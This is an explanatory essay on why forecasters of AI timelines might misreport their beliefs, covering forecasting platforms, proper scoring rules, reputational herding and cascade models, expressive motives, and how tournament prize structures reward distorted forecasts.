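# Expressive and reputational motives in AI forecasting communities

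## Public AI forecasts and the motives behind them

AI forecasting means putting probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that an AI system will match people at most intellectual work before 2030. A person's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of ability are usually called their *AI timelines*. Thousands of people publish theirs on forecasting websites, in surveys and essays, and in bets with one another. Journalists and policymakers quote these forecasts as evidence of how fast the technology is moving.

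Someone who publishes a 60% forecast tells readers how likely she thinks an event is, but readers will also draw conclusions about whose side she is on and how well she understands the subject. If she adjusts the number to influence those conclusions, the forecast becomes less useful to anyone who takes it at face value. Critics accuse both camps in the debate over AI timelines of doing this. They suspect people who forecast early dates of seeking drama or showing loyalty to a community that worries about AI, and people who forecast late dates of wanting to look sober. Assessing either charge starts with where the forecasts come from and what the forecasters stand to gain.

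### Where people publish AI forecasts

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts on science, technology and politics, is a much-cited source of predicted dates for AI milestones. Users stake no money. They enter a probability or draw a curve over possible dates, and the site combines the entries into a community prediction, which is the median forecast with extra weight on recent ones. Metaculus hides this figure when a question first opens so that early answers do not influence later ones, and by default it leaves bots out of the calculation. Its best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work an educated person can. In December 2026 the question had about 1,900 forecasters and an estimate of 15 April 2030.

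Metaculus users earn mostly reputation. "Metaculus points" were the main score until late 2023. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a Baseline score and a Peer score have replaced them. The first compares a forecast with pure chance, and the second compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Cash prizes are modest, and the Metaculus Cup that runs from late August 2026 to New Year's Day has a prize pool of $5,000. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus says that leaderboards, prizes and medals help motivate its forecasters, but it ranks "a desire to be right", curiosity, public service and fun above them.

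Humans have recently found it harder to rank highly. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five AI agents in the top ten of the summer cup. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that Metaculus' ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots in a separate contest that season, but by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question.

Manifold is a play-money market where users bet a currency called mana for or against an outcome, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. As of November 2026, Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review* says users start with about 1,000 mana, which they can donate to charity but cannot turn into cash. The site asks for no proof of identity in ordinary use, and anyone can open a market on almost anything. Manifold's help page describes its traders as "competing for social prestige and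 a sense of progression".

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme on crowd forecasting, produced the term *superforecaster*, for a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and a public site, Good Judgment Open. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, users post probabilities with their reasoning, cannot delete their forecasts, and compete on leaderboards against the crowd's median accuracy. They can become superforecasters through "elite accuracy, along with quality comments and collegiality", so the impression a forecaster makes on other people counts as well as her accuracy.

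People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, which Schlesinger (2026), in *Prospective prophets profit*, calls the world's largest prediction market platforms. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, reports that they handled billions of dollars in wagers during the summer's football World Cup. A share that pays one dollar if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit from it.

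Expert panels and public bets are older than the websites and still in use. Panel organisers put the same questions to a chosen group of specialists or superforecasters and publish the pooled answers. People who disagree about AI bet against each other under their own names, so they risk their credibility as well as their money.

### How a score rewards honesty

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Good Judgment Open adds the squared difference for the "no" side, so the same forecast scores 0.18 there, and its scores range from 0 to 2.

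The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Suppose someone believes a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Under this rule, her expected score is 0.72 if she says 17% and 0.80 if she says 5%, so she can expect to do better by exaggerating.

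To see why the Brier score does not, take an invented forecaster, Nora, who privately thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and publishes 60%. Write q for her belief and p for the number she publishes. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right depends only on Nora's belief. The second is zero when she publishes that belief and grows with the square of the difference between her forecast and her belief. Her expected score would be 0.21 if she published her belief, but publishing 60% makes it 0.30. The logarithmic score behind Metaculus' system is also proper, though it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

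So a proper rule worsens the expected score for misreporting, here by 0.09, but doesn't prevent it. Nora will still report 60% if she values something else about that number more than the lost accuracy. The rule also guarantees only that honest reporting gives the best expected score, which may not give the best chance of winning a prize or a high rank based on that score.

### Why Nora might publish 60%

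One possibility is that Nora has an *expressive motive*, meaning she gives an answer for the satisfaction of affirming an identity or a side, whether or not the answer is accurate. She may count herself among the people who take AI seriously, and feel that answering 60% is part of taking it seriously. She might enter the same number on an anonymous form, since this motive doesn't require an audience.

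In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander describes what may be a mild case of expressive trading on Manifold. He asked traders which of about six possible book reviews would get more than 125 likes. Only 44% of his reviews get that many, yet every book traded above 44%, including a dry textbook on a notoriously obscure form of psychoanalysis. He guessed that people bought "yes" to vote for books they liked. Some of them may simply have hoped to sway his choice, which adds persuasion as a further motive. A forecaster who publishes an early AI date to get governments to act is also trying to persuade, and she may care little about her identity or standing.

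Someone has a *reputational motive* when they choose a forecast for what an audience will conclude about them. Nora may expect readers to take 60% as a sign that she has inside knowledge, or that she will fit in at an organisation where she hopes to work. Whether the motive raises or lowers her forecast depends on the audience. In a university department where people who predict early dates seem gullible, she might publish 10% while holding the same belief.

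Alexander wrote in 2022 that he had never heard anyone mention a Metaculus score in casual conversation, and that no reader had asked for his before deciding how much to trust him. If that is still typical, a forecaster's reputation depends largely on how people react to her forecasts and arguments when she publishes them, long before anyone can check them.

The remaining explanations involve no pose, and some of the likely ones are honest errors. Nora's 30% may refer to AGI as she understands the word, and her 60% to a weaker system that she wrongly thinks the question describes. She may also have entered 60% last year, changed her mind, and forgotten to update her forecast. Metaculus leaves a forecast standing until its author changes or withdraws it.

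New shared information can create a gap between what a forecaster said earlier and what she believes now. Nora told a friend 30% in the spring, then read the same new results as everyone else, and now believes 60%. The friend sees a discrepancy, but Nora has only learned from the results. If she instead moved to 60% because people she respects hold that view, without checking their reasons, that is *deference*, and it can be sincere.

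Self-selection can make a group's published forecasts unrepresentative even when each person publishes what she believes. Suppose people who give an event a 30% chance find AI forum discussions overheated and drift away, while people who give it a 60% chance stay and post. The typical published forecast is then 60%, which is higher than the typical view among everyone who looked at the question. Asking a wider range of people would address this, but hiding names or raising the stakes would not.

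### Why AI leaves more room than sport or elections

Sports fans and partisans have many expressive motives, and betting on one's own team is not a rational exercise. But they soon learn whether they were wrong, because a match ends in two hours and an election on a known night. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so its forecasters may never learn whether they were wrong.

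People also have less reason to correct an implausible forecast when the question will not resolve for years. Alexander found a market that gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming US president, and calculated that betting 1,000 mana against him would tie it up for two and a half years to earn about 35. The same neglect seems to affect AI questions. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a collection of 123 forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, showed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 78% chance before 2040. If both forecasts use the same definition of AGI, they cannot both be right, because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040.

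Public AI forecasts often lack a single definition of the outcome. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one user who wanted to bet objected that such experts are biased. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator proposed to resolve the question by whether the system that met Metaculus' criteria felt general enough to call AGI. The handful of traders there put 76% on the Metaculus definition being too weak. Even the criteria for a mathematics medal were disputed. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders debated whether a model could qualify by solving the problems after the competition, and deferred to Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two AI researchers whose disagreement lay behind the question. When a forecast made for show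 turns out wrong, a vague definition lets the forecaster save face by saying she meant a different kind of AGI.

The small number of results also makes exaggeration hard to detect. Nora believes the event has a 30% chance of happening, so by her own estimate she has a 30% chance of scoring better by reporting 60% than by reporting her true belief. Over many questions, exaggerating this much worsens her score by an average of 0.09 per question, but luck can hide the loss at first. If every question were independent and had the same 30% chance, it would take about 37 of them for the expected loss to reach twice its standard error. A football bettor can get through that many in a month, but nobody has 37 independent resolutions on the arrival of AGI. Narrower AI questions, such as whether a model will reach a benchmark score by December, resolve quickly and so leave less room for posing.

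Finally, many of the people who forecast AI also work on it, fund it or campaign about it, and so do their friends. Metaculus describes its community as "often inspired by altruistic causes", and one of its founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of technologies such as AI. Changing their minds about AI timelines can therefore make these forecasters doubt a career choice or strain their friendships, which rarely happens with sports forecasts. This overlap doesn't prove that anyone skews their forecasts.

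### Copying or common evidence

*Herding* means reporting closer to other people's forecasts than one's own information warrants. If ten forecasters all publish 60%, each may have studied the same results and reached the same conclusion, or one may have done the work and the other nine followed. An outsider can't tell which happened from the agreement alone, but in the second case the ten forecasts reflect only one person's information. This matters because averaging a crowd's forecasts works by cancelling errors, and errors cancel only if they are at least partly independent.

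Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether Metaculus users had begun to copy AI chatbots after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, Spiro checked whether the community prediction moved towards language models' answers. It tended to, with a correlation of 0.20, but this could happen without copying, because people who follow the news move towards what eventually happens, and the models' answers generally lie in that direction too. Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining association with the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some copying may still have occurred, since the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

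Spiro also found that three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar errors without seeing one another's answers. Across 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro suggests overlapping training data as one cause. People who read the same papers and blogs also have overlapping sources, though to a lesser degree.

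The correction that kept Spiro from a false conclusion requires an outcome, and there is none yet for the date of AGI. Meanwhile, forecasters receive evidence and opinion together. In December 2026, the "key factors" on the Metaculus AGI page included a post in which the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes its own timelines, argued that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) now looked likely in 2027. A forecaster who moves her date after reading it may be responding to the data in the post, to the group's change of mind, or to the prospect of looking out of touch.

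Lone forecasts are also hard to interpret. Someone who publishes 5% when the community forecast is 60% may be trying to get noticed by reporting a number further from the others than her information warrants, which is called *contrarian exaggeration*. Or she may know something about chip supply that the others do not. The outcome will not show which explanation is right, because even if 60% is the correct probability, there is a 40% chance that the event will not happen and she will appear to have known better than the community.

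Studying these motives requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. If researchers randomly choose which forecasters see the crowd's number, both groups still read the same news, so a difference between them must come from seeing the number. To tell sincere deference from posing, researchers need to hold fixed what a forecaster knows and change who will learn her answer. If Nora writes 30% on a form that nobody can trace to her and 60% under her own name the same afternoon, concern for her reputation explains the difference better than new evidence does. If she writes 60% both times, she may believe it, or she may be affirming a side in private.

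## Models of forecasters who care how they look

Around 1990, economists began building formal models of advice from people who care about their reputation, mostly with company managers and stock analysts in mind. In these models, someone has private information (a *private signal*), and an audience tries to work out how good that information is. Which way she distorts her report depends on who is in the audience, whether they ever learn the outcome, and whether she knows how good her information is.

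### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which he is. Employers judge them by their decisions and by how the investment turned out. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that the second manager may engage in *reputational herding*, where he copies the first and ignores what he privately knows because copying protects his reputation.

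Their argument assumes that smart managers' information overlaps. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding* that smart people each observe "a piece of the same truth", while dumb people observe unrelated noise. When two managers make the same bad investment, employers may conclude that an unforeseeable shock misled two smart people, an excuse that a manager who fails alone doesn't have. Similarly, an AI forecaster who fails to predict a milestone can say that nobody saw it coming if all her colleagues missed it too.

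Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this overlap strengthens herding but isn't necessary for it. Suppose an audience gives some milestone a 45% chance, and each forecaster has independent evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. The first forecaster has evidence for "no" and honestly says so. If the second has evidence for "yes", the two pieces of evidence cancel and she is back at 45%. "No" is still the better guess, so she repeats it. With symmetrical evidence like this, the reason to copy disappears only if the audience started at exactly 50%, the special case that Scharfstein and Stein assumed.

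### One forecaster and one audience

A forecaster can also herd on public opinion when no colleague has spoken before her. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, reduced the problem to one expert and one evaluator. The expert doesn't know her own ability and cares only about the evaluator's opinion of it. She receives a signal and sends a message, which is called "cheap talk" because it doesn't directly affect her payoff. The evaluator later sees the outcome, compares it with the message, and revises his opinion of her ability.

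To see what happens, take another invented forecaster, Mara. Her audience gives an AI milestone a 30% chance of happening next year, and so did she until she ran some tests of her own. Tests like hers point the right way 60% of the time, and they point to "yes". By Bayes' rule, her probability becomes

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%.

If the audience wants a yes or a no and will judge Mara on whether she is right, she says "no". She would have said the same if the tests had pointed to "no", which would have lowered her probability to 0.12/0.54, or 22%. She isn't lying, since "no" is her best guess, but the audience can't learn anything about her tests from her answer.

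The same thing happens if the audience uses her answer to judge her skill. Suppose 40% of people in Mara's position are skilled and run tests that are right 75% of the time, while the other 60% run tests that are right half the time, which gives the average accuracy of 60%. An audience that takes her answer at face value will think there is a 50% chance she is skilled if she turns out right and a 25% chance if she turns out wrong. Given her beliefs, she can expect the audience's estimate to average 35% if she says "yes" and 40% if she says "no".

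Mara's own estimate of her skill should now also be 35%, because her tests disagreed with a well-founded expectation, and bad tests do that more often than good ones. By saying "no" she conceals the disagreement. A shrewd audience will realise that she says "no" whatever she finds, so it will leave its estimate of her skill at 40%.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster whose evidence is right 60% of the time gives an honest yes or no only when the audience's own probability is between 40% and 60%. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, the range widens to between 10% and 90%. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the theory by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, also found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

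If Mara's audience had given the milestone a 70% chance, she would have said "yes" even after tests that pointed to "no". Her actual "no" therefore does not come from a preference for late dates.

### Why stating a probability only partly helps

Suppose Mara can publish 39% instead of choosing between yes and no. Anyone who knows that she started at 30% can now work out that her tests pointed to "yes". Whether she will publish 39% depends on how the audience judges her.

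A forecaster should report her true probability if her audience has committed to judging her by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that honesty is also best when forecasting a quantity, such as economic growth, if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors.

Employers and readers seldom make such a commitment. They draw whatever conclusions they can, and from 39% they can infer that Mara's tests disagreed with what everyone expected. Suppose they take her forecast at face value. Her expected reputation is then 35% again if she publishes her honest number, 39%, and 40% if she publishes 22%, the number she would have reached had her tests agreed with the audience.

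The same incentive affects forecast dates. Suppose the audience expects AGI in 2040, Mara's private evidence alone suggests 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2035. Listeners who expect honesty would infer from this that her evidence suggested 2030, which Mara thinks is probably five years too early. She would rather they thought her evidence suggested 2035, so she publishes the forecast an honest person with that evidence would make, which is the middle of 2037. In general, if an honest forecaster gives her own evidence a weight of *w* and the audience's expectation a weight of 1 − *w*, a forecaster who adjusts her forecast in this way gives her evidence a weight of *w*².

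Only the last two and a half years of Mara's shift are a distortion. She was right to move from 2030 to 2035, because the audience's expectation contained information she lacked. Honest forecasts therefore also cluster around the prevailing view.

An audience that understands Mara's incentive can avoid being misled, but it can't learn everything she knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, an early draft of this theory, concluded that an expert "can credibly transmit only the direction but not the intensity" of her information. Listeners can believe Mara when she says AGI will come earlier than they think, but they can't rely on her to say how much earlier. Her forecasts are then less precise than honest ones, but they don't lean systematically towards the consensus.

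### When a long shot impresses

Some audiences especially admire people who correctly predict something unlikely. Suppose Mara's audience gives her *R* times as much credit for a correct "yes" as for a correct "no", and no credit for a wrong answer. After tests that point to "yes", she will say "yes" if 0.39*R* is greater than 0.61, which is true when *R* is above about 1.56. After tests that point to "no", she will still say "yes" if 0.22*R* is greater than 0.78, which is true when *R* is above about 3.5.

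Between those two values her answer depends on her tests, so an audience that moderately admires long shots leads her to reveal information she would otherwise suppress. Credit in line with the odds (0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times as much) falls within this range. If *R* is above 3.5, she says "yes" whatever the tests show, and the audience again learns nothing. This is probably the case for someone who builds an audience by predicting upheaval and whose readers remember the hits and forgive the misses.

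An audience can have good reasons to admire boldness. So far Mara has not known how skilled she is, but if she knows that her tests are right 75% of the time, a "yes" result raises her probability from 30% to 56%, and she sincerely says "yes". A forecaster who knows that his tests are worthless stays at 30% whatever the result. A "yes" is then a sign of skill before anyone learns the outcome, so the unskilled forecaster is tempted to say it too. In the version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model where experts know their ability, the less able ones sometimes contradict the prevailing view, so contradicting it is a weaker sign of skill.

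In models with numerical forecasts, people who want to look skilled exaggerate how much they disagree with the consensus. Skilled forecasters have better evidence, so their honest forecasts are further from the consensus on average. If an audience knows this and expects honest forecasts, anyone can look more skilled by moving their forecast further from the consensus. Contests that reward only the best forecast give people a separate reason to stand out, whatever they know about their own skill.

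Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, extended the problem to a manager who makes a series of decisions about one project. The market sees his decisions but not the true state of the project. At first he exaggerates his own information to look like a fast learner. Later he becomes too reluctant to change course when new information arrives, since a large change would suggest that he had judged badly before. An AI forecaster under the same pressure would start with a startling date and later be too slow to revise it, whether that meant moving a forecast of 2060 earlier or a forecast of 2027 later.

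Other reputational models predict the opposite pattern. Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that young managers who know little about their own ability should be cautious, and that older ones who have learned they are good should exaggerate. So whether newcomers to AI forecasting turned out to be bolder or more cautious than veterans, some reputational theory would fit. The comparison would be informative only with evidence about what the forecasters knew of their own skill and whether their audience could check the results.

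### Copying without a reputational motive

People who care only about being right can still copy one another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reviewing. Because he can't judge its quality perfectly, it is sensible for him to lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee who hears about both rejections has even more reason to do so, although the first rejection may have strongly influenced the second.

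This process is an *information cascade*, and it can start quickly. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol consider in turn whether a milestone will happen. They begin at 50%, each has independent evidence that is right 60% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Ann's evidence points to "no", and she says so. Bob also says "no". Carol knows that Bob's evidence may have pointed to "no" too, or that it may have pointed to "yes", which would have left him at 50%, so he tossed a coin. Allowing for both, she puts the chance at 37%. If her own evidence points to "yes", she rises only to 47% and still says "no". Everyone after Carol faces the same choice, so they all say "no" as well.

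Later forecasters gain very little from the size of the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer. If *a* is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the chance is

*a*(*a* + 1) / [2(1 − *a* + *a*²)],

which is about 63% when *a* is 0.6. A person who ignored everybody else would be right 60% of the time. If people could see each other's evidence as well as their answers, a large enough crowd would be almost certain to get it right.

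The yes-or-no format causes much of the trouble. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, explains that cascades usually disappear when people can adjust their answers by small amounts. Carol would say 47% after evidence for "yes" and 28% after evidence for "no", so the people after her could tell which she had seen. Strict cascades should therefore be less common on a platform that collects probabilities than in conversations where people describe their timelines only as "short" or "long". But when only an exactly correct answer is rewarded, people may copy a predecessor's exact number, because changing it even slightly would forfeit the reward if he was right.

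Order and status also matter. If Ann goes first and everyone knows that her evidence is slightly better than theirs, everyone after her, starting with Bob, will copy her, and the crowd's forecasts will reflect only her evidence. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted from least to most senior, which limited this effect. Metaculus does something similar when it hides the community prediction on a new question. Overconfident people can also help, because they act on their own evidence and so reveal it to those who come after them.

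Cascades are fragile because everyone in them knows how little evidence they rest on. One modest piece of public news can reverse the answers of hundreds of people. But Bikhchandani and colleagues expect conformity to become harder to dislodge the longer it lasts when people conform because others punish dissent. An abrupt change in a community's timelines after a genuinely minor announcement would therefore fit a cascade better than fear of disapproval.

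### The pleasure of taking a side

The standard account of expressive motives comes from the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky, who set it out for voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). If the wrong party's victory would cost a voter $1,000, and her ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, voting for the wrong party costs her an expected hundredth of a cent. Even slight satisfaction from affirming her side will therefore decide her vote, much as it decides which team a fan cheers for.

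The economist Bryan Caplan extended the argument from votes to beliefs and called the result *rational irrationality*. He argues that people allow themselves comfortable beliefs when mistakes do them little harm, and think more carefully when the harm grows. Brennan and Lomasky would say that Nora, the forecaster from earlier who publishes 60%, knows she believes 30%, while Caplan would say that she sincerely believes 60% and would arrive at 30% only if she had a reason to think harder.

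Both versions involve a trade-off between accuracy and expression. Write *q* for the probability Nora would give after careful thought and *p* for the one she publishes. Let *S* be the size of the accuracy stake, and π the chance that the question resolves while she still cares about the result. Let *b* measure how much she enjoys publishing a higher number. For someone who enjoys affirming the sceptical side, *b* is negative. Leaving out terms that don't depend on *p*, her payoff is

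*U*(*p*) = *bp* − π*S*(*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the expressive payoff. The second is the expected penalty for misreporting under a Brier score, multiplied by the effective stake. Her best choice is

*p* = *q* + *b* / (2π*S*),

up to the limits of 0 and 1. If *q* is 30%, *b* is 0.6 and π*S* is 1, she publishes 60%. If the stake doubles, she publishes 45%, and if it becomes ten times as large, she publishes 33%. If π*S* falls to 0.4, she publishes 100%, although she enjoys taking a side no more than before.

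So a larger stake should shrink expressive distortion in proportion. It should bring rival camps closer together to the extent that they disagree for show, and leave sincere disagreements unchanged. But the change need not be smooth. Nora may enjoy only being on the "yes" side, so that any number above 50% satisfies her equally. Moving from 30% to 50% costs her 0.04π*S*, and she will drop back to 30% only when that exceeds what the satisfaction is worth to her. A small payment that changes nobody's answer therefore doesn't rule out an expressive motive.

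A stake can also change forecasts by giving people a reason to do more research, which may change their honest views. If the bet is public, it can also change forecasts by adding an audience.

### Rival predictions for AI forecasters

None of these mechanisms inherently favours early or late dates. They differ in what they pull a forecast towards, and in how forecasts should change when researchers alter the conditions under which people answer.

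| Mechanism | Pull on the forecast | Hide the forecaster's name | Hide other people's answers | Raise the accuracy stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shading to look well informed | Towards what the audience expects | Distortion shrinks | Little change if she already knows what they expect | Distortion shrinks |
| Exaggerating to look skilled | Away from what the audience expects | Distortion shrinks | Little change if she already knows what they expect | Distortion shrinks |
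| Information cascade | Towards earlier answers | Copying continues | Copying stops | Copying continues unless people gather more evidence |
| Expressing a side | Towards the side's position | Distortion mostly remains | Distortion mostly remains | Distortion shrinks |

Most of these models assume that the audience eventually learns the outcome. For AGI, that may take decades, and the people who matter to a forecaster's career are forming their opinions now. Suppose Mara's audience still gives the event a 30% chance but will never find out whether she was right. An audience that takes her answer at face value will put the chance that she is skilled at 35% if she says "yes" and 44% if she says "no", so she will say "no" whatever her tests show. When the audience could check, she would answer honestly as long as its own probability for the event was between 40% and 60%, but now she has a reason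 to misreport unless that probability is exactly 50%.

This agrees with a 1996 model by Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak. As Ottaviani and Sørensen describe it, the stock market assesses a manager's decision before anyone knows the result, and he leans towards the conservative choice. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the market can't check the result either, but the young manager exaggerates. The outcomes differ because listeners interpret disagreement differently. Mara conforms if they take it as a sign that her tests are poor, and exaggerates if they take it as a sign that she has learned something they haven't.

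Expressive motives are also stronger when a question resolves far in the future, because π approaches zero and even a mild preference for one side can push a forecast to the extreme. All these accounts therefore imply that forecasts of AGI should depend more on audience and allegiance than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores do, even when the same people make both. A good record on benchmark questions would give listeners some evidence of Mara's skill, and so less reason to judge her by whether she agrees with them about AGI. But she could still move her AGI date five years in either direction to suit them without hurting that record.

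## How scores and prizes reward misreporting

A forecaster who isn't trying to support a side or impress an employer may still misreport her beliefs if she wants to finish first. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty only from people who want the best average score. But forecasting sites rank their users and usually give prizes and titles to those at the top. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that organisers rarely pay people according to their proper scores outside experimental labs.

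### Ten contestants and one prize

Suppose Nora and nine others enter a contest with a single question, whether an AI milestone will happen this year. All ten know that the chance is 30%. The lowest Brier score wins the only prize, and a random draw settles ties. If everyone reports 30%, each has a 10% chance of winning.

Nora can win much more often by reporting 29%. She then has the best score whenever the milestone doesn't happen, so she wins 70% of the time, while her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. The others can work this out too, and they undercut one another until everyone reports 0%. Anyone who then reports a higher number wins alone if the milestone happens, which raises their chance of winning from 10% to 30%.

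Contestants have no reason to change their reports only when some report 100% and the rest report 0%. If *k* of them report 100%, each of those wins 0.3/*k* of the time, and each of the others wins 0.7/(10 − *k*) of the time. These chances are equal when *k* is 3, and everyone again wins 10% of the time. If one of the three switched to 0%, she would win 8.75% of the time, and if one of the seven switched to 100%, she would win 7.5% of the time. Anyone who went back to an honest 30% would never win, because somebody else would always be closer to the outcome.

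So ten contestants who agree that the chance is 30% publish three forecasts of 100% and seven of 0%. Individually, these forecasts have an average expected Brier score of 0.42, twice that of honest ones. The ten forecasts still average 30%, so a reader who sees them all can recover what the contestants know, but a journalist who quotes only one reports a probability that none of them believes.

The average is this exact only if the contestants coordinate so that three take one side and seven take the other. If each has to pick a side at random, she should choose 100% about 29% of the time, and the average of ten such reports will typically miss by about 14 percentage points. This error is typically smaller in a larger crowd. Pfeifer (2016) proposed using the effect deliberately, in contests where players pick winners and the share who pick a team is used as its probability of winning. In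 six years of such contests, covering 1,037 college lacrosse games, these shares were more accurate than two sets of benchmark probabilities.

Contests to predict a number or a date have a similar problem. Suppose several forecasters honestly expect AGI in about 2035, but agree that it could easily come ten years earlier or later. If one of them instead reports a date slightly earlier or later than all the others, that forecast will be closest for almost every outcome on that side. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-question example of this kind, in which such a move raises a contestant's chance of winning to nearly 50%.

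The crowd may even benefit from misreporting. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) modelled a contest in which the closest number wins and each forecaster has some public and some private information. The contestants exaggerate their private information, and their average is more accurate than that of honest forecasters. Honest forecasters all use the same public information, so a simple average gives it too much weight, and the exaggeration offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make good use of honest reports.

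Some contestants think this way. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The title of superforecaster is a similar prize. The Good Judgment Project gave it to the top 2% of its forecasters, along with a paid trip to a conference. Someone just below the cut-off has little to lose from a few bold forecasts, since finishing far below it is no worse than narrowly missing it.

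### Luck in short tournaments

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the rules then in force at Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a research centre at Georgetown University.

To measure how much misreporting could help, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions with numerical answers, using Metaculus' scoring rule. One player knew the exact distribution that each answer would come from, and 30 others guessed it with errors. Luck alone would put a player in the top three about 9.7% of the time. The player who knew the distributions got there 13.46% of the time when she was honest, 16.2% when she distorted the centre and spread of her forecast on one question, and 17.3% when she distorted the spreads on two. The last two figures are the best results among many distortions, each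 tested in 5,000 simulated tournaments, so they probably overstate the gain a little.

In their simulation of ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who reported honestly were less likely to reach the top five than unskilled ones. The most successful group was as skilled as the honest one, but its members changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. An honest 50% always scores 0.25, while a forecast of 100% scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The gamble worsens the score by 0.25 on average, but half the time it puts the forecaster 0.25 ahead of honest rivals, which can decide a close contest.

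Metaculus found that luck played the same role in its own records when it designed new leaderboards in 2023. It first tried ranking users by average score, but the leaders had each answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, all the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. It eventually treated anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having answered 40, with a score of zero on each of the added ones.

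### A score that rewarded false alarms

Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell would have rewarded misreporting even if forecasters had no rivals, because both averaged a forecaster's scores over the time a question was actually open. Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a certain AI model within a year. There is a 10% chance that the company releases it within the first two weeks, and otherwise it won't release it at all. If the company releases the model, forecasts from the first two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open all year and they determine only 2/52 of the score.

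A forecaster who reports *p* for the first two weeks and 0% after that has an expected score of

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*².

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* is about 74%. Honestly reporting 10% gives 0.081, and reporting 74% gives 0.026.

Many AI questions have this structure, because a milestone can be reached on any day before the deadline, but a miss can be confirmed only at the end. The flawed rule would therefore have pushed forecasts towards early dates, even among people who didn't want to sound dramatic. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The forecasts started very high and then fell, which is consistent with the incentive, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this consciously. Forecasts would have followed much the same pattern if forecasters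 had honestly overestimated the chance of a crisis.

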